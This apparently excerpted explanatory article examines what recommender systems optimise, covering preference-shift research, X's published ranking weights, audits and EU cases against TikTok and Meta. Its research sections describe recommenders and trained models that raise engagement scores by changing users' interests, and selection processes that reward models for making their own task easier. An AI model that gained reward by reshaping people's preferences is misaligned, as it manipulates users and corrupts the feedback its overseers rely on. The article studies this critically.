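The loop can also change who uses the platform. In another example, 1,000 users divide almost equally into two groups. People in one group have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, and people in the other have a 40% chance. Those who receive none leave, and newcomers tend to resemble whoever remains. The second group shrinks to a small minority. Satisfaction could appear to rise in surveys of current users because dissatisfied users had left.

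### Raising the score by changing the user

In the example with opposing items, the recommender changes people's interests as a side effect of matching items to them. A system trained to maximise engagement over many visits could also increase engagement by changing people's interests, if some interests are easier to satisfy than others.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his current standards but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third, so over three or more steps, converting him is the highest-scoring policy.

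Asking Bob again would not reveal the problem, because the converted Bob approves. Retraining on new survey answers could therefore reinforce the change. Limiting how far ahead the system plans removes some incentives of this kind but leaves others. A system that considers only the next click has a reason to choose clickbait, since it ignores the later loss of trust.

The paper compares eight ways to decide whose judgement the system should try to satisfy, and finds a weakness in each.

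| Judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The user can't change their mind, or gets a life they come to dislike |
| What the user would have thought at each moment without the system | The system can't help the user develop beyond that, and may still cause unwanted changes |
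| The user's at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The user's immediate reaction | Clickbait, and less capable systems |
| One version of the user that designers consider right | Designers must choose it, and the system may still push the user away from it |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

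A complete ban on influence would also rule out useful systems, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change.

The earlier paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated the problem with artificial users whose tastes drifted towards whatever their feed made convenient. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which allowed for more engagement. The table shows how well the items users chose matched their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

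| What the recommender maximised | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Maximising long-run engagement produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have valued at about zero. Adding the other two scores to the objective largely prevented this, as expected, because the system was then training on them. It also reduced engagement by about 30%.

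A real platform cannot observe tastes directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the recommenders with and without the added scores, but underestimated the harm from the one that maximised only long-run engagement. A platform that used such a model to check a new recommender before launch might therefore underestimate the damage.

### Can short-sighted training prevent this?

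*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a second layer of optimisation can give a system an incentive to change people for later gain, even when the system learns only from immediate results.

In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With enough models, the guesses often rose, because this selection favoured models that had made their task easier.

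They also simulated a news feed in which people became more interested in whatever topic appeared first. The same selection process made predictions more accurate, but people's interests changed faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving models between separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

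Companies may create a similar incentive when they launch whichever version of a feed scored best over several weeks, because a version can score well by changing its users, even if its model was trained only on immediate clicks. Krueger and colleagues did not study launch decisions, and their simulation cannot show how strong this effect is on a real platform because they built the changes in users' interests into it.

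### What has happened on real platforms?

Field experiments show that a feed's effects can outlast the feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the algorithm's influence persisted in the accounts people followed, which retraining a model would not change. If creators keep making what an old objective rewarded, that objective can also continue to shape the catalogue.

None of these experiments shows that a recommender raised its score by changing what people wanted. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. The sleep-reminder experiment doesn't measure it either, because its researchers think the recommender discovered a taste that people already had. It is hard to tell from viewing records alone whether a system discovered a taste or created it.

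The risk also depends on how far ahead real systems optimise. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as still largely experimental, although Kuaishou and Pinterest have used it in parts of their live systems. Pinterest also uses downstream rewards to optimise further ahead without reinforcement learning.

### Tests that could catch these failures

The sleep campaign would have looked successful if the platform had judged it by how many people saw a reminder. Measuring late-night use revealed the reversal, and comparing the same random groups after the boost ended showed that the reversal lasted. Many experiments, including the ten-day ones on hostile posts on X, end too early to show whether an effect lasts.

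Longer tests can also reverse a conclusion, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality penalties did. Some effects may take even longer to appear. The University of St.Gallen, where a co-author of the X study works, suggests that party identity may need much more than a few weeks to change.

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups usually share a model and a catalogue, so what the system learns from one group can affect the other. This may have made the sleep campaign's effect look smaller than it was. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes how to reduce this problem by dividing the content as well as the users. It reports that, over three months on one of the largest short-video platforms, deliberately showing people new and little-known videos made more of the catalogue discoverable and improved their long-term experience. An experiment that divided only the users would have missed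 much of that benefit, because both groups would have gained from the discoveries.

Platforms also need to measure outcomes that the system does not train on. For a sleep campaign, the obvious outcome to measure is sleep. To detect changes in taste, a platform could give a random group of users less personalised recommendations for several months, then ask them and users of the usual feed to rate the same varied set of videos. Differences in the ratings would show how the usual feed had changed what people liked, but not whether the change was for the better. If engineers later tuned the feed to improve one of these measures, they would need a different measure to check the result.

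## How can outsiders check or change a platform's objective?

Engineers inside a platform can run long experiments and look up which metric was used to decide each launch. Outsiders usually see only the feed, so they can show that it favours some posts, but not why. For example, the researchers who turned X's algorithm on and off could not explain its conservative tilt. Explaining it fully would take several kinds of information, each answering a different part of the question.

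| Information | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula and weights | How much a predicted reply counts compared with a predicted like | Which posts the models expect people to reply to |
| Trained models and training data | Which posts get high predictions, and whose behaviour the models learned from | Why the company chose its weights |
| Metrics for launches and teams | What the company adjusts the weights to increase | Whether users benefit when those metrics rise |
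| Measured outcomes | What the feed does to people | Which part of the system causes it |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that a platform can disclose its signals and its definition of engagement without releasing any code, but that privacy generally prevents it from releasing trained models.

### What X's code shows

X, then called Twitter, first published ranking code in March 2023. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it, setting aside code that the main feed no longer uses. In 13 places, the trace led to something X had not published. All 30 ranking weights were set to zero in the public code, and the real values were supplied when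 the system ran. The code therefore showed which kinds of engagement X predicted, but not which ones it rewarded.

The audit also shows how an influence on ranking can become harder to see. In the 2023 code, a paid blue checkmark multiplied an author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or remained only in unused code, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. The model may have learned to favour paying authors, disfavour them or ignore the checkmark, and nobody can tell which without the trained model.

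X published a rewritten system in January 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). On August 13, X added much of what had been missing, including the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
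|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Clicking "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights apply to the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not to their counts. X added a note explaining this the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The note also said that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

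When a platform publishes the real weights, outsiders can check some claims about its objective. Every signal in the table is a form of behaviour, so these weights reward engagement, though they favour sharing over liking. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X had cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. By August 2026, it counted ten times as much. The change should reduce the advantage of posts that start arguments, though its effect also depends on the new model's predictions.

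The weights keep changing. Mick, who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty shrank from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Anyone who tracked only the "Not interested" weight would have thought the penalty had become harsher.

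### What the code leaves out

X now labels posts that push people to reply, and according to its published description, predicted replies to those posts no longer count. Mick found the code for this but could not confirm that it was active, because one switch is not public. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists larger omissions, including the instructions given to X's language model, the trained values of the ranking model and the advert auction. Outsiders can run a small version of the ranking system on synthetic data to study how the software works, but they cannot use it to study what the live model has learned about real people.

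Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Ten days later, IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) reported that X had not named any auditors or described a review process.

Even a complete and verified formula would not show what X was trying to achieve with it. The published code would be the same whether X changed the "Not interested" weight because users in a test gave better survey answers or because they spent more time in the app.

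Disclosure also helps people who want to game the ranking. Within days of the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice about which signals to aim for.

### Publishing the metrics

*Better Feeds*, by a working group of researchers and people with industry experience (Moehring and colleagues), recommends that the law require platforms to disclose their goals as well as their formulas. Platforms would have to publish the data and weights behind their recommenders, the metrics they use for long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the feed. If a team's success depends on time spent this quarter, outsiders would learn more about the objective from that fact than from a list of weights that the team can change next week.

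The group also wants platforms to offer a choice of recommenders, including at least one designed for long-term value. Minors would get a feed of that kind by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what benefits them. Outside the United States, the group recommends making a feed designed for long-term value the default for adults too.

Platforms would have to run "holdout" experiments continuously, withholding all design changes from some users for at least 12 months to measure the effects of those changes over time. They would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them. Many platforms already use holdout experiments to judge their teams, so the main changes would be publication and auditing.

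These rules would still let a company define "long-term value" as it likes, including as retention, though publishing the metric would at least expose that choice to criticism. A holdout also only compares this year's feed with last year's. If both maximise engagement, the experiment measures the effect of a year's adjustments, not the effect of the objective. To measure the objective's effect, a platform would have to give some users a feed with a different objective for the same period.

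The group also proposes that, outside the United States, platforms publish samples of their most widely seen public posts and of what people see in a typical session. Researchers could use these samples to measure, for example, how much hostile content a feed shows, without knowing any weights.

### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language and to offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Approved researchers can request non-public data, which may include code. Articles 34 and 35 also require the platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks from recommender design. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest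 platforms, used these articles to challenge the design of feeds.

In February, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and said the constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission wants TikTok to change the app's design. Otherwise, TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported target of $186 billion for 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

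The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram on July 10. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission again objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce risks to users' mental health, including children's.

On November 6, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission preliminarily faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures to reduce it.

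*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the finding with TikTok's own 2025 risk report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing too many similar videos on themes that are allowed but may be harmful in quantity. TikTok does not say in the report how much repetition these models permit. It cites removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that its measures work. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets five sad videos in a row. A relevant measure would be how often, and for how long, people receive such sequences.

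The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision in any of the three cases. Companies can respond to preliminary findings first, and the process is slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against the company, and that case concerned the checkmark, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

### Rules for the interface and rules for the ranking

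Infinite scroll and autoplay are features of the interface, so TikTok could remove both without changing its ranking model's weights or the video it puts first. Removing them could help, because a pause gives people a chance to consider leaving. But the platform would still have a reason to fill each screen with whatever made people most likely to continue.

The rabbit-hole finding goes further because it concerns the recommender's output. TikTok could comply by limiting how many similar videos a person receives in a given time, but the system would still maximise the same quantity within that limit. Regulators could check the limit from outside by creating test accounts and counting the videos, which is much easier than establishing what a company optimises for. But a limit protects people only from the themes it covers.

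A rule on the objective would require a platform to give less weight to predicted engagement or to optimise for something else. None of the three findings appears to do this directly, although the February finding comes close by objecting to highly personalised recommendations. *Better Feeds* proposes such a rule, through defaults that serve long-term value. This would address the source of the problem, but someone has to define the new target and check that the company follows it.

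### Turning the ranking off

A chronological feed avoids the problem of choosing a target, and it is easy to check. In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a Digital Duty of Care bill that would make platforms offer one. According to *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026), platforms would have to prompt users to turn ranking off. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as making algorithms opt-in. The difference could determine how many people use a chronological feed, since most would probably keep the default.

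Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing on September 10 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop steeply. He said that companies, brands and publishers end up overwhelming the feed.

Constantin replies that legislators see heavy use as the harm, so the bill is meant to reduce engagement. That doesn't address Mosseri's claim that people are also much less satisfied, which, if true, may mean they are losing something they value. But Meta does not appear to have published the data behind either figure. "As much as 50%" could describe an average user or an extreme group, and a satisfaction score depends on the question and on who answers. People who have just lost a familiar feed may also answer differently once they have had time to follow and unfollow accounts. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, users only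 slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, though Instagram may differ.

Mosseri's point about brands has more support. Moehring and colleagues also warn that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour, because an account can return to the top by posting again. Constantin adds that Instagram's ranking helped create the problem by rewarding professional accounts for posting in volume, and that these accounts won't stop just because the ranking is removed. *Better Feeds* therefore argues that platforms don't have to choose between today's feeds and chronological ones. A platform could keep personalisation, and even some engagement signals, while optimising for something its users value more.
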